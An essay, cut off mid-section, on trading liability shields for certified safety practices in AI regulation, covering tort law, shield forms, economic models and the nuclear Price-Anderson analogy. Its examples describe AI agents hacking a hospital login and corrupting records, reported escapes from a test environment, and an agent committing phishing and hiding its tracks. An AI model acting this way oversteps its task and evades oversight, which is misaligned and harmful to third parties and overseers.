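# Trading Liability Shields for Required Safety Practices in AI Regulation

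## What the bargain is and how a liability shield works

Several recent proposals for regulating artificial intelligence offer developers a trade. A company that adopts a set list of safety practices, and lets an outside body check them, becomes immune from certain lawsuits if one of its systems later hurts somebody. This protection is a liability shield, a rule that blocks, limits or hinders a lawsuit that an injured person could otherwise bring. A shield that a company gets only by meeting stated conditions is called a conditional shield, or safe harbor.

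*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out one of the fuller versions of the bargain. The government would authorize private bodies to certify that companies training the most capable AI models meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that joined would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of their models, but not from suits under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball was then a fellow of Fathom, which sponsored a similar 2025 California bill and hoped to become a certifying body itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

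The bargain has political appeal because legislators who lack the votes to mandate safety practices may still have the votes to offer a liability shield in exchange for them, and companies like to know in advance which lawsuits they will face. It disadvantages people who get hurt and can no longer sue. Whether it also reduces safety is harder to say. Fear of lawsuits is one reason developers are careful, so the required practices have to make up for any caution lost when the shield reduces that fear. To judge the trade, we first need to know what an injured person could have done in court without the shield.

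### The lawsuits a shield would block

Tort law lets a person harmed by another's wrongful or dangerous conduct sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. Under California's general rule, which is typical, people are liable for injuries they cause on purpose or through a lack of ordinary care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this liability gives injured people some recourse, and the risk of it leads everyone else to act reasonably beforehand. Lawyers call these two functions compensation and deterrence. Compensation is possible without deterrence, since a public fund could pay every victim in full and leave the people who caused the harm with no reason to change.

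Most tort suits allege negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the injured person) must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is a loss that money can measure. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show both that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it is the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. This can be the hardest step for software, because the plaintiff must show not only that an AI system did something terrible, but also that a particular precaution a reasonable company would have taken would have stopped it.

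Negligence is also narrower than people tend to assume. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects that courts in AI cases will likewise ask whether a company used well-established alignment and safety techniques, but probably not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

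Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. Courts have long applied it to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and they apply a version of it to products. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable to injured users and consumers even if it was as careful as it could be. (The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, and courts often follow them.) Most courts have since let injured bystanders sue too. Liability for a product's design is somewhat less strict than the name suggests, because many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to proving negligence.

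A plaintiff who wins collects compensatory damages, which cover the loss, including repairs, medical bills, lost income and pain. Courts can add punitive damages as punishment, but only for conduct much worse than carelessness. To get them in California, the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than for the rest of the case.

### What a certificate is worth without a shield

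In March 1928 two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that might have led them to seek shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, and the owners could fairly argue that they had followed the industry's usual practice. The federal appeals court in New York held them liable anyway, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote that usual practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry can lag behind, so courts "must in the end say what is required."

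Neither following industry custom nor complying with government regulation generally rules out a finding of negligence. Under sections 13 and 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts volume on physical and emotional harm, both are evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. Section 4 of the volume on products liability treats a product's compliance with safety regulations similarly. Breaking a safety statute, however, generally does establish negligence. Courts usually justify this difference by treating regulations as minimums, which officials write before they know everything that can go wrong. There are exceptions, such as medicine, where professional custom has traditionally set the standard of care, but a software company could not count on one.

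Under current law, an AI developer can show a jury its safety certificate, and the jury can weigh it against the other evidence. A conditional shield gives the certificate more legal force, and how much more depends on the form the legislature chooses.

### One hospital and seven forms of shield

Suppose a developer sells access to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, and an authorized body has certified the agent. A market-research firm asks the agent to compile a list of heart surgeons. One hospital keeps its staff directory behind a login page. The agent finds a flaw in the login software, gets in, and corrupts the database that holds patient records and operating schedules. The hospital spends $6 million rebuilding its systems and loses another $4 million in income because it has to cancel operations. The hospital is not the developer's customer,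 and the research firm neither wanted nor expected a break-in.

The case is invented, but four nonprofit groups have alleged similar events. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that hundreds of agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside online platform, and that in another incident an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database.

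The outcome for the hospital depends on both the shield and what its lawyers can prove, so this example uses three versions of the evidence. In the first, the lawyers find no precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have stopped the break-in. In the second, the developer's own test logs show the agent getting around login pages twice before release. Nobody followed up, though an inexpensive restriction would have fixed the problem. In the third, a manager read those logs, understood them, and released the agent anyway to meet a launch date. This angers the jury, which adds $20 million in punitive damages.

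What the hospital collects, in millions of dollars, if negligence law governs its claim:

| Form of shield | No carelessness provable | Careless | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Affirmative defense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Liability only for recklessness | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Cap of $3 million on all damages | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Relief from punitive damages only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
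| No-fault fund that pays repair costs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Preemption, with no exception | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats an otherwise sound claim if the defendant proves it. Here the developer has to prove that the agent held a valid certificate on the day of the break-in. If it does, the test logs and the manager's conduct no longer matter unless the hospital can defeat the defense. The hospital can challenge the certificate, for instance by showing that it had lapsed or covered a different version of the agent, or argue that one of the statute's exceptions applies. The table is based on a statute with an exception only for intentional misconduct, which would not cover the manager, who was reckless but meant no harm.

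A rebuttable presumption requires the court to assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital proves otherwise. This is often a small concession, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, and a presumption that ordinary evidence can overcome adds little to that burden. In the hospital's case, the logs are enough to overcome it. Legislatures can strengthen the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence or by restricting what counts as a rebuttal. Texas does the latter for makers of products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. The plaintiff must show either that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the company withheld or misrepresented information about the product's risks. Under a rule like that, the hospital would have to challenge the certification standard itself, and it might well recover nothing even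 in the version of the case where the developer was careless.

A shield can also raise the level of fault that the plaintiff must prove, typically from negligence to recklessness. The Restatement definition of recklessness requires both that the defendant knew of the danger, or knew facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position, and that the precaution was so small a burden relative to the danger that skipping it showed indifference. The hospital still has the burden of proof, and now it has to prove more. Logs that nobody read are probably not enough, but an email from the manager is. Much then depends on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its documents.

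A liability cap is an upper limit on what a defendant can be made to pay. Under a cap, the hospital must still prove everything it would have to prove without one, but it collects less. The most important feature of a cap is whether it applies to each victim or to each incident. If a $3 million cap applies to each victim, the hospital gets $3 million. If it applies to each incident, and the same flaw let copies of the agent into thirty hospitals that day, the hospitals split the $3 million and get $100,000 each.

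A shield against punitive damages doesn't reduce compensation. The hospital still has to prove negligence, and if it does, it recovers its whole loss. The shield matters only when the defendant's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages.

Under a no-fault fund, the hospital applies for compensation instead of suing. It has to show an administrator that a covered AI system caused a listed kind of harm, but nobody has to prove or disprove fault. This is the only row in the table where the hospital does better than with no shield, because it receives something in the version where it couldn't prove carelessness. But payments follow a fixed schedule, which in this example leaves out lost income. The developer pays into the fund and doesn't have to prove anything. If careful and careless companies pay in at the same rate, the fund compensates people but does little to deter carelessness.

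Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, which may include state tort law. The developer raises it but often has little to prove, since a judge mainly has to decide what Congress meant to displace. The hospital can therefore lose in the first months of the case, before it has seen any logs. Preemption need not depend on a certificate or any other condition, and a state legislature cannot undo it. The hospital's best hope would be a savings clause, a provision stating which existing laws or rights to sue the new statute leaves in place.

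### The terms that decide how much the public gives away

Two shields of the same form can differ enormously in how much compensation they deny injured people, depending on which claims they cover, a detail that gets much less attention than the headline. The 2025 California bill used an affirmative defense and covered claims for personal injury and property damage, which include nearly everything the hospital could sue for. Courts generally do not let someone with no prior relationship to the defendant recover purely financial losses in negligence, so the hospital can recover its $4 million in lost income only if the loss follows from property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether data is property, so even a claim based on the corrupted database might fail. A shield for "property damage" therefore removes the claim the hospital was most likely to win and leaves only claims that would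 probably have failed anyway.

Who loses the right to sue also matters. A developer can already limit many of its customers' claims through its terms of service, and customers who dislike the risk can go elsewhere. The hospital never agreed to any such terms. Weil argues more broadly that people with no market relationship to an AI company have no leverage over how it designs its systems, so liability matters most in their case. A shield that blocks claims by people who have no contract with the developer gives it protection it could not have obtained by contract.

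A shield can also distinguish between misuse by a person and conduct by the system. Ball's proposal protects developers from liability for user misuse. If the research firm had told the agent to break in, that shield would apply, and the hospital would have to sue the research firm, which may not have $10 million. In this case the firm did nothing wrong, so the shield seems not to apply and the hospital can still sue the developer. The California bill did not make this distinction. Lawyers would fight over the cases in between, such as whether a user who types "get me the list, whatever it takes" has misused the agent.

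How much a shield protects a developer depends on its exceptions. The California bill had one exception, for intentional misconduct. Extending it to recklessness would change the last column of the affirmative-defense row from zero to $30 million. An exception for companies that mislead their certifier would also matter, especially if the developer never showed the certifier its logs.

Setting a certificate's duration is difficult because developers update the inner workings of their models almost weekly, as Ball notes, so a certificate may describe a system that no longer exists. For that reason, Ball would rather regulate the company than the model. Under the California bill, the shield depended on whether the system was certified when the plaintiff was injured, and each certifying body had to propose which updates would require a new certificate. The bodies had to be reapproved every three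 years, and the attorney general could revoke a body's approval if a system it had certified caused significant harm. On that wording, revoking a body's approval would not help the first hospital, because the certificate was valid at the time of the injuries.

### What a developer stands to lose in court

A shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Say the hospital has a 40 percent chance of proving carelessness, with no prospect of punitive damages. Its $10 million claim then costs the developer $4 million on average, plus legal fees. An affirmative defense is worth that $4 million and most of the fees. The $3 million cap is worth $2.8 million, and relief from punitive damages is worth nothing. If the hospital's chance were 5 percent, the affirmative defense would be worth half a million dollars, and a company that had to adopt expensive safety practices to get it might sensibly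 decline. Under strict liability, with the break-in easy to prove, the defense would be worth nearly the full $10 million. The safety practices a legislature can get companies to adopt in exchange for a shield thus depend on how much liability the companies face without it. In late 2026 that liability is uncertain, though it has grown.

A San Francisco court is coordinating product liability suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported twelve suits when the court coordinated them in February, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 by December 1. Many come from people who blame the chatbot for a suicide or a mental breakdown. The plaintiffs typically plead strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn in the same suit.

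On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also filed separate suits against OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, with particular attention to children. The complaints also mention "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Deceiving the public is a consumer protection charge, so a shield like Ball's, which covers only tort claims, would not protect OpenAI from most of this liability. It also would not block the nonprofits'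 suit over escaped agents, because they are seeking a court order rather than damages.

So far, courts have mostly decided whether cases may go ahead. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that software is not a product under strict liability law. Federal judge Anne Conway rejected that argument at this early stage, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She also let most of the other claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The parties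 settled before any appeals court could consider the question, so the ruling has little binding force, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*. Earlier, a California judge ruled that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims against them.

Google also failed in July 2026 to get a defamation suit over false AI-generated statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The California bill's shield would not have covered this kind of claim either, because a defamed person suffers neither physical injury nor property damage.

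The lawsuits most like the hospital's were brought by people who never used the product. In one, a family blames ChatGPT for feeding the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI failed to get the federal case dismissed or paused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but that dispute was procedural and arose because a related case was already under way in state court. In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If judges accept that argument, developers already have much of the protection against misuse claims that Ball would have them earn.

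The hospital's situation, in which the system did the damage and no human meant any harm, is less tested. Weil gives a similar example in which an agent told to start a profitable business turns to phishing and identity theft and covers its tracks. The user was careful, and the victims may not be able to name any precaution the developer failed to take, so possibly nobody is liable. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay in such a case. Without such a law, a shield for the autonomous acts of AI agents may protect companies from claims that would often have failed anyway.

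Two federal defenses could still protect AI developers from liability. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many of the early chatbot suits rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, for harm to a young user, on either ground. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes that ruling as an early success for plaintiffs and predicts that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, most of these tort claims would probably fail. Developers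 would then have little reason to accept costly safety practices in exchange for a shield against them.

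## What economic theory predicts about a developer's care

If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it gains by spending a dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). Economists judge safety laws by how close they bring companies to that level of care. Lawsuits push companies toward it by making them pay after an accident, and regulation by telling them beforehand which precautions to take. A conditional shield trades lawsuits for something close to regulation, so its effect on safety depends on how well each would work.

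### Four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the basic work on this question. His 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it leaves the decision about how much care to take with the person who knows the situation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the example of a tree that might fall on a neighbor's garage, a risk a regulator would know little about. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones. But sometimes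 the regulator knows more, for instance about health risks that only specialists can assess. Companies that underestimate a danger also underestimate the lawsuits it will bring, so they take too little care.

AI developers may well be more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models such a developer, whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. In the model, charging the developer for expected or actual harm generally fails to produce the right amount of testing and release. Staged approval does better, because the regulator can require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide on wider release. A 2023 version of the paper reported that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal, provided testing was cheap. Competition could make the optimism worse. *Liability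 and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the risks.

A court can't collect more than a company has. A company with $1 billion in assets loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it may cause, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it. It also has little reason to insure itself fully. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of liability coverage and is mostly paying to cover $90,000 of losses that would have fallen on somebody else. Regulation avoids the problem because the company has to take the precaution before anything goes wrong.

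Companies also avoid paying for harm when nobody sues. Victims may not know who hurt them. If an AI agent corrupts a hospital's database, for example, the hospital might never learn whose agent it was. The harm may also take years to appear, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to inspect everybody, while lawsuits cost money only after an accident. But those lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

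### Why economists usually recommend using both

These factors allow the two systems to be used together, which Shavell concludes is "generally socially advantageous." An example in Shavell's 1983 paper shows why. Each company knows how much harm it could cause, somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000, but the regulator knows only that range. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a company that would cause the average harm of $55,000.

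Now suppose victims can also sue, companies have assets of $80,000, and a company that causes harm has a 90 percent chance of being sued. The best standard falls to $70. It raises spending only at companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend over $70 for fear of being sued.

A $70 standard is good enough only because lawsuits push the more dangerous companies to spend more. If a legislature turned the same standard into a safe harbor, barring lawsuits against any company that met it, every company would spend exactly $70, and by Shavell's formula accidents would be about five times as likely as under the $86.12 standard. A safe harbor would therefore need a stricter standard than one regulators wrote as a minimum.

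In another case from Shavell's example, giving up lawsuits does no damage because regulation alone works as well as regulation and liability together. Companies in this case have only $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, a threat so weak that no company does more than the best standard requires.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar recommendation from different assumptions. In their model, companies can always pay damages and victims always sue, but the rule is negligence and nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand. Spending more on care makes an accident less likely and improves the company's chances in court if one happens. When the legal standard is fairly clear, a little extra care takes a company safely past it, so companies tend to overspend. They tend to underspend when the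 standard is very unclear, because a little extra care hardly changes the odds in court and they may escape liability without it.

Their 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of an area with a very unclear standard. AI is a plausible example today. A regulatory minimum helps in such a case because companies know that courts won't accept anything less, though it makes matters worse if companies are already overspending on care. Here too the best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because uncertainty about what a court might demand makes companies do more than the minimum. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, completed the proof, which needs a mild extra assumption.) A safe harbor appeals to companies largely because it removes that uncertainty, but this also removes their reason to exceed the minimum.

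### Precautions that nobody can check

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in 1991. If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill their students for the test and neglect everything else. The employer sometimes does better by paying a flat salary.

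A conditional shield strongly rewards precautions that an outsider can verify, such as running a list of tests or limiting who can copy a model. It is much harder to verify that engineers took a strange test result seriously, or that managers would really have delayed a launch over it, because only the developer can observe or judge these precautions.

Lawsuits solve this problem under strict liability, because any precaution that prevents accidents saves the company money, whether or not anyone sees it. They may not solve it under negligence because, as Shavell points out, a court can't demand a precaution it can't observe, such as checking the rearview mirror often. But a court can observe more than a certifier can, because it looks back after the accident, when it is clearer what went wrong, and can order the company to hand over its emails.

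Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this concern in comments on a draft report by a California working group on AI policy. They warned that safe harbors based on fairly light requirements, such as transparency and outside verification, would greatly weaken companies' incentives to take "measures that are not expressly required." The size of this effect depends on the numbers, and an invented example helps show which ones matter.

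### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause one accident, with harm *H* of $10 billion. The developer has assets *W*. It can take a checkable precaution for $20 million, an uncheckable one for $15 million, both, or neither, and its choice determines the chance of an accident, *p*. For now, assume that liability is strict, that victims always sue, and that lawsuits cost nothing to run. The developer then chooses the precautions that minimize

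cost of precautions + *p* × min(*H*, *W*)

where min(*H*, *W*) means whichever of the two is smaller, since the developer can't lose more than it has. This is Shavell's formula with the chance of a lawsuit set to 100 percent. The last three columns are in millions of dollars and add the cost of precautions to the expected loss.

| Precautions | *p* | Total for society | Total for a developer with $3 billion | Total for a developer with $8 billion |
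|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 100 | **30** | 80 |
| Checkable only | 0.6% | 80 | 38 | 68 |
| Uncheckable only | 0.7% | 85 | 36 | 71 |
| Both | 0.3% | **65** | 44 | **59** |

Society does best when a developer takes both precautions. The $8 billion developer does, but the $3 billion developer takes neither. The break-even point is $5 billion, because the two precautions together cost $35 million and cut *p* by 0.7 percentage points, and 0.7 percent of $5 billion is $35 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, I chose numbers for which each precaution also breaks even on its own at $5 billion.

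Now the legislature offers a full shield to any developer that takes the checkable precaution. A developer that accepts pays $20 million and faces no further liability, so it skips the uncheckable precaution. A developer that would otherwise take neither precaution expects to lose 1 percent of its assets, so it accepts if it has more than $2 billion. Richer developers, whose precautions and expected damages would otherwise total more than $50 million, also accept.

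The legislature could instead require the checkable precaution and leave liability unchanged. Every developer then spends the $20 million. A developer adds the uncheckable precaution if 0.3 percent of its assets is more than $15 million, which again means assets above $5 billion.

| Developer's assets | Liability only | Voluntary shield | Required precaution plus liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | Neither, 1% | Neither, 1% | Checkable, 0.6% |
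| $2 billion to $5 billion | Neither, 1% | Checkable, 0.6% | Checkable, 0.6% |
| Over $5 billion | Both, 0.3% | Checkable, 0.6% | Both, 0.3% |

The shield makes midsized developers safer and large ones more dangerous, and the smallest ignore it. Requiring the precaution while keeping liability gives the lowest *p* in every row. (This assumes that requiring one precaution doesn't make the other more expensive, for example by tying up the same engineers.)

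The companies that gain most from the shield are also the ones that would take less care under it. A developer with $3 billion saves only $10 million, while a developer with $10 billion saves $45 million, because the larger one had been spending $35 million on precautions and expecting to pay $30 million in damages. On these numbers, large developers would be the most eager supporters of a shield, and lawmakers should hesitate most over offering it to them.

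The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion, which puts them in the bottom row. But every company is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion in harm, and a further precaution costing $500 million would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $100 million, and fear of lawsuits won't make it spend the $500 million.

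### Changing the assumptions

The bottom row assumes that liability works well on large developers. Suppose instead that victims of an accident have only a 40 percent chance of winning, however careful the developer was. A developer with $10 billion then expects to lose $40 million if it takes neither precaution. Taking both would cost $35 million and reduce that loss by only $28 million, so it takes neither. The shield costs $20 million, which is less than the expected loss, so the developer still accepts it. The shield now makes this developer safer, because without it the developer would take no precautions. If victims had less than a 20 percent chance of winning, the developer would turn the shield down.

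Optimism has a similar effect. Suppose the same developer is certain to be held liable but thinks every probability in the example is a third of its true size. It takes neither precaution under liability alone, but it will still pay $20 million for a shield. In general, the shield increases care when the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make a developer careful but strong enough that escaping it is worth the cost of the required practices. That range can be narrow, and a legislature would struggle to know whether a given company is in it.

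The shield's effect also depends on whether developers would otherwise face strict liability or negligence. If a court applies a negligence standard perfectly but can see only the checkable precaution, a developer that takes this precaution already owes nothing. The voluntary shield then changes no developer's behavior and has no effect on safety. The strongest reply to the worry about uncheckable precautions is therefore that the law may have been doing nothing to encourage them.

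I think courts would sometimes detect a missing precaution, and they wouldn't need to do so very often to give the developer a reason to take it. If a developer with $10 billion takes only the checkable precaution, it still has a 0.6 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected harm of $60 million. Internal documents might reveal the missing precaution and lead a court to hold the developer liable. If the chance of that exceeds one in four, the expected damages exceed $15 million and the developer is better off taking the precaution. A shield that ends the case before anyone can ask for those documents would remove this incentive.

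Better checking would also help, because the damage in the bottom row comes entirely from the precaution that the certifier can't verify. If a certifier could verify both precautions, the legislature could require both. The shield would then cost $35 million and attract every developer with more than $3.5 billion, and it wouldn't reduce any developer's care.

Litigation costs favor the shield. Liability leads a developer with at least $10 billion to take both precautions, and the total cost to society is $65 million, including $30 million in expected harm. If litigation costs another dollar for each dollar of damages, the total rises to $95 million, compared with $80 million plus the cost of certification under the shield. Ignoring certification costs, the shield has the lower total cost once litigation costs more than 50 cents per dollar of damages, even though accidents are twice as likely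 under it. Shavell's estimates are above that level, but they cover the liability system as a whole, and a few lawsuits over one enormous accident would probably cost less per dollar of damages than thousands of small ones.

### When a shield lets a good product exist

The analysis so far assumes that the developer will release its model and chooses only how much care to take. The best argument for a shield is that liability can stop a release that would have done more good than harm.

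Suppose the release is worth $200 million before subtracting the costs of precautions and accidents, but the developer captures only $50 million of that. The rest goes to users and to people who benefit from what users do with the model. A developer with $10 billion faces a cost of at least $65 million under full liability, so it cancels the release. With the shield, its cost is $20 million, so it goes ahead. Society gets $200 million of value, pays $20 million for the precaution and bears $60 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $120 million. Requiring the precaution while keeping full liability would also stop the release. Cancelling the release eliminates the chance of an accident but loses that net gain, so the lowest accident risk isn't always the best result.

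Liability deters only developers that can afford to pay damages. A developer with $3 billion expects to lose $30 million if it takes neither precaution, so under liability alone it releases the model without either.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) develops this argument formally, using the example of a company deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. The plant has benefits that the company can't charge for, such as energy independence. But after an accident, a court may wrongly conclude that a safe design needed extra precautions, and fear of that mistake can stop companies from building safe plants. A regulator who judges the design beforehand can reassure companies by limiting their liability, and this can be worthwhile even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes.

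The argument depends on a gap between what the activity is worth to society and what the company earns from it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that without this gap, strict liability with damages equal to the harm produces the right amount of both care and activity, so regulation adds nothing. They also assume that the government can't subsidize the activity. In the invented example, a subsidy of a little over $15 million would lead the company to release the model with both precautions, for a net gain of $135 million before counting the cost of raising the money.

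How much court error matters depends on the legal rule. In my example, the developer withholds the model even if courts make no errors, because strict liability charges even a careful developer for accidents. Under a negligence rule with fully informed courts that made no mistakes, the developer would take both precautions for $35 million, owe nothing, and release the model, so no shield would be necessary. Court errors would prevent the release only if courts found a careful developer negligent after more than half of accidents. If the developer captured $40 million instead of $50 million, one wrong verdict in six would be enough. The case for a shield is therefore much stronger for products that earn developers little profit but benefit many others than for highly profitable products.

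Even when all these conditions hold, the developer may not need complete immunity. Suppose the legislature requires the checkable precaution and caps damages at $4 billion. The developer's total cost is $44 million, so it releases the model with the same precaution as under the shield, and victims of an accident get up to $4 billion instead of nothing. Schwartzstein and Shleifer reach a similar conclusion. In their model, full immunity for complying with a safety standard is best only if the activity is worth having even from companies that wrongly skip precautions. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without eliminating them. They think some vaccines may meet this test and airplane maintenance doesn't, and write that preemption "should be quite rare." A less valuable AI model would also fail the test. If the release were worth only $70 million and the developer still captured $50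 million, the developer would release a model under the shield that costs society $80 million.

### If a mandate can't pass

Requiring precautions while keeping liability is the safest option in the worked example, but supporters of the bargain can reply that nobody is offering it. If a legislature has the votes for a shield but not for a mandate, the choice is between the shield and liability alone. In the example, the shield cuts the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points for each midsized developer and raises it by 0.3 points for each large one, so it reduces accidents overall if there are more than three midsized developers for every four large ones. This comparison treats all accidents as equally harmful, which favors the shield, because a large developer's model will usually have more users and can do more damage.

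Liability also has the political advantage of already existing. Weil and Arnold argue that it requires less agreement about the danger than rules do, because companies pay large sums only if the disputed harm happens. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect to pay very little, but will therefore also see very little reason to be careful. A mandate would do the most good when applied to that developer.

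## Nuclear power: capped liability with compulsory insurance

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, it combined a mandate with a limit on liability, two things that AI bills usually treat as alternatives. Commercial reactor operators must have a federal license, follow detailed safety rules and buy insurance, and the law caps what the industry can owe the public after an accident. The arrangement has lasted almost seventy years, and several proposals for AI copy parts of it.

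### Why reactor builders wanted a cap

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors, but they couldn't buy enough insurance. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of liability cover. By pooling their money, they could offer $60 million for nuclear power, which was still far less than a bad accident could cost. In March 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the government estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

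Power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the nuclear business unless Congress limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Large companies had the most reason to worry. General Electric also sold turbines, locomotives and light bulbs, and it could have lost all of those businesses because of an accident at one customer's reactor. A small company would have had less reason to worry because it was judgment-proof, meaning it had too few assets to pay a large damages award.

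The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. It capped liability at $560 million per accident, with $60 million from insurers and $500 million from the federal government. It's hard to know how many reactors the cap made possible, since companies that want a cap have an incentive to say they can't build without one. But the shortage of insurance was real. The economic case for a liability cap is also strongest when companies can't get enough insurance, because fear of ruin can keep out those that would have done more good than harm.

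Congress has renewed the Act several times. The 2024 extension lets the NRC add new reactors to the Act's coverage until the end of 2065, and reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### Who pays after an accident

Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. One pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), provides all of this insurance and is the first to pay claims. A site with a single reactor paid about $1.1 million for the insurance in 2025.

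If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. These payments are called retrospective premiums because nobody owes them until after an accident. Owners pay at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if that isn't enough. With 95 reactors in the plan, the first $500 million and the retrospective premiums, including the surcharge, total about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on liability.

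What each party would pay for one accident at one reactor, leaving aside legal costs:

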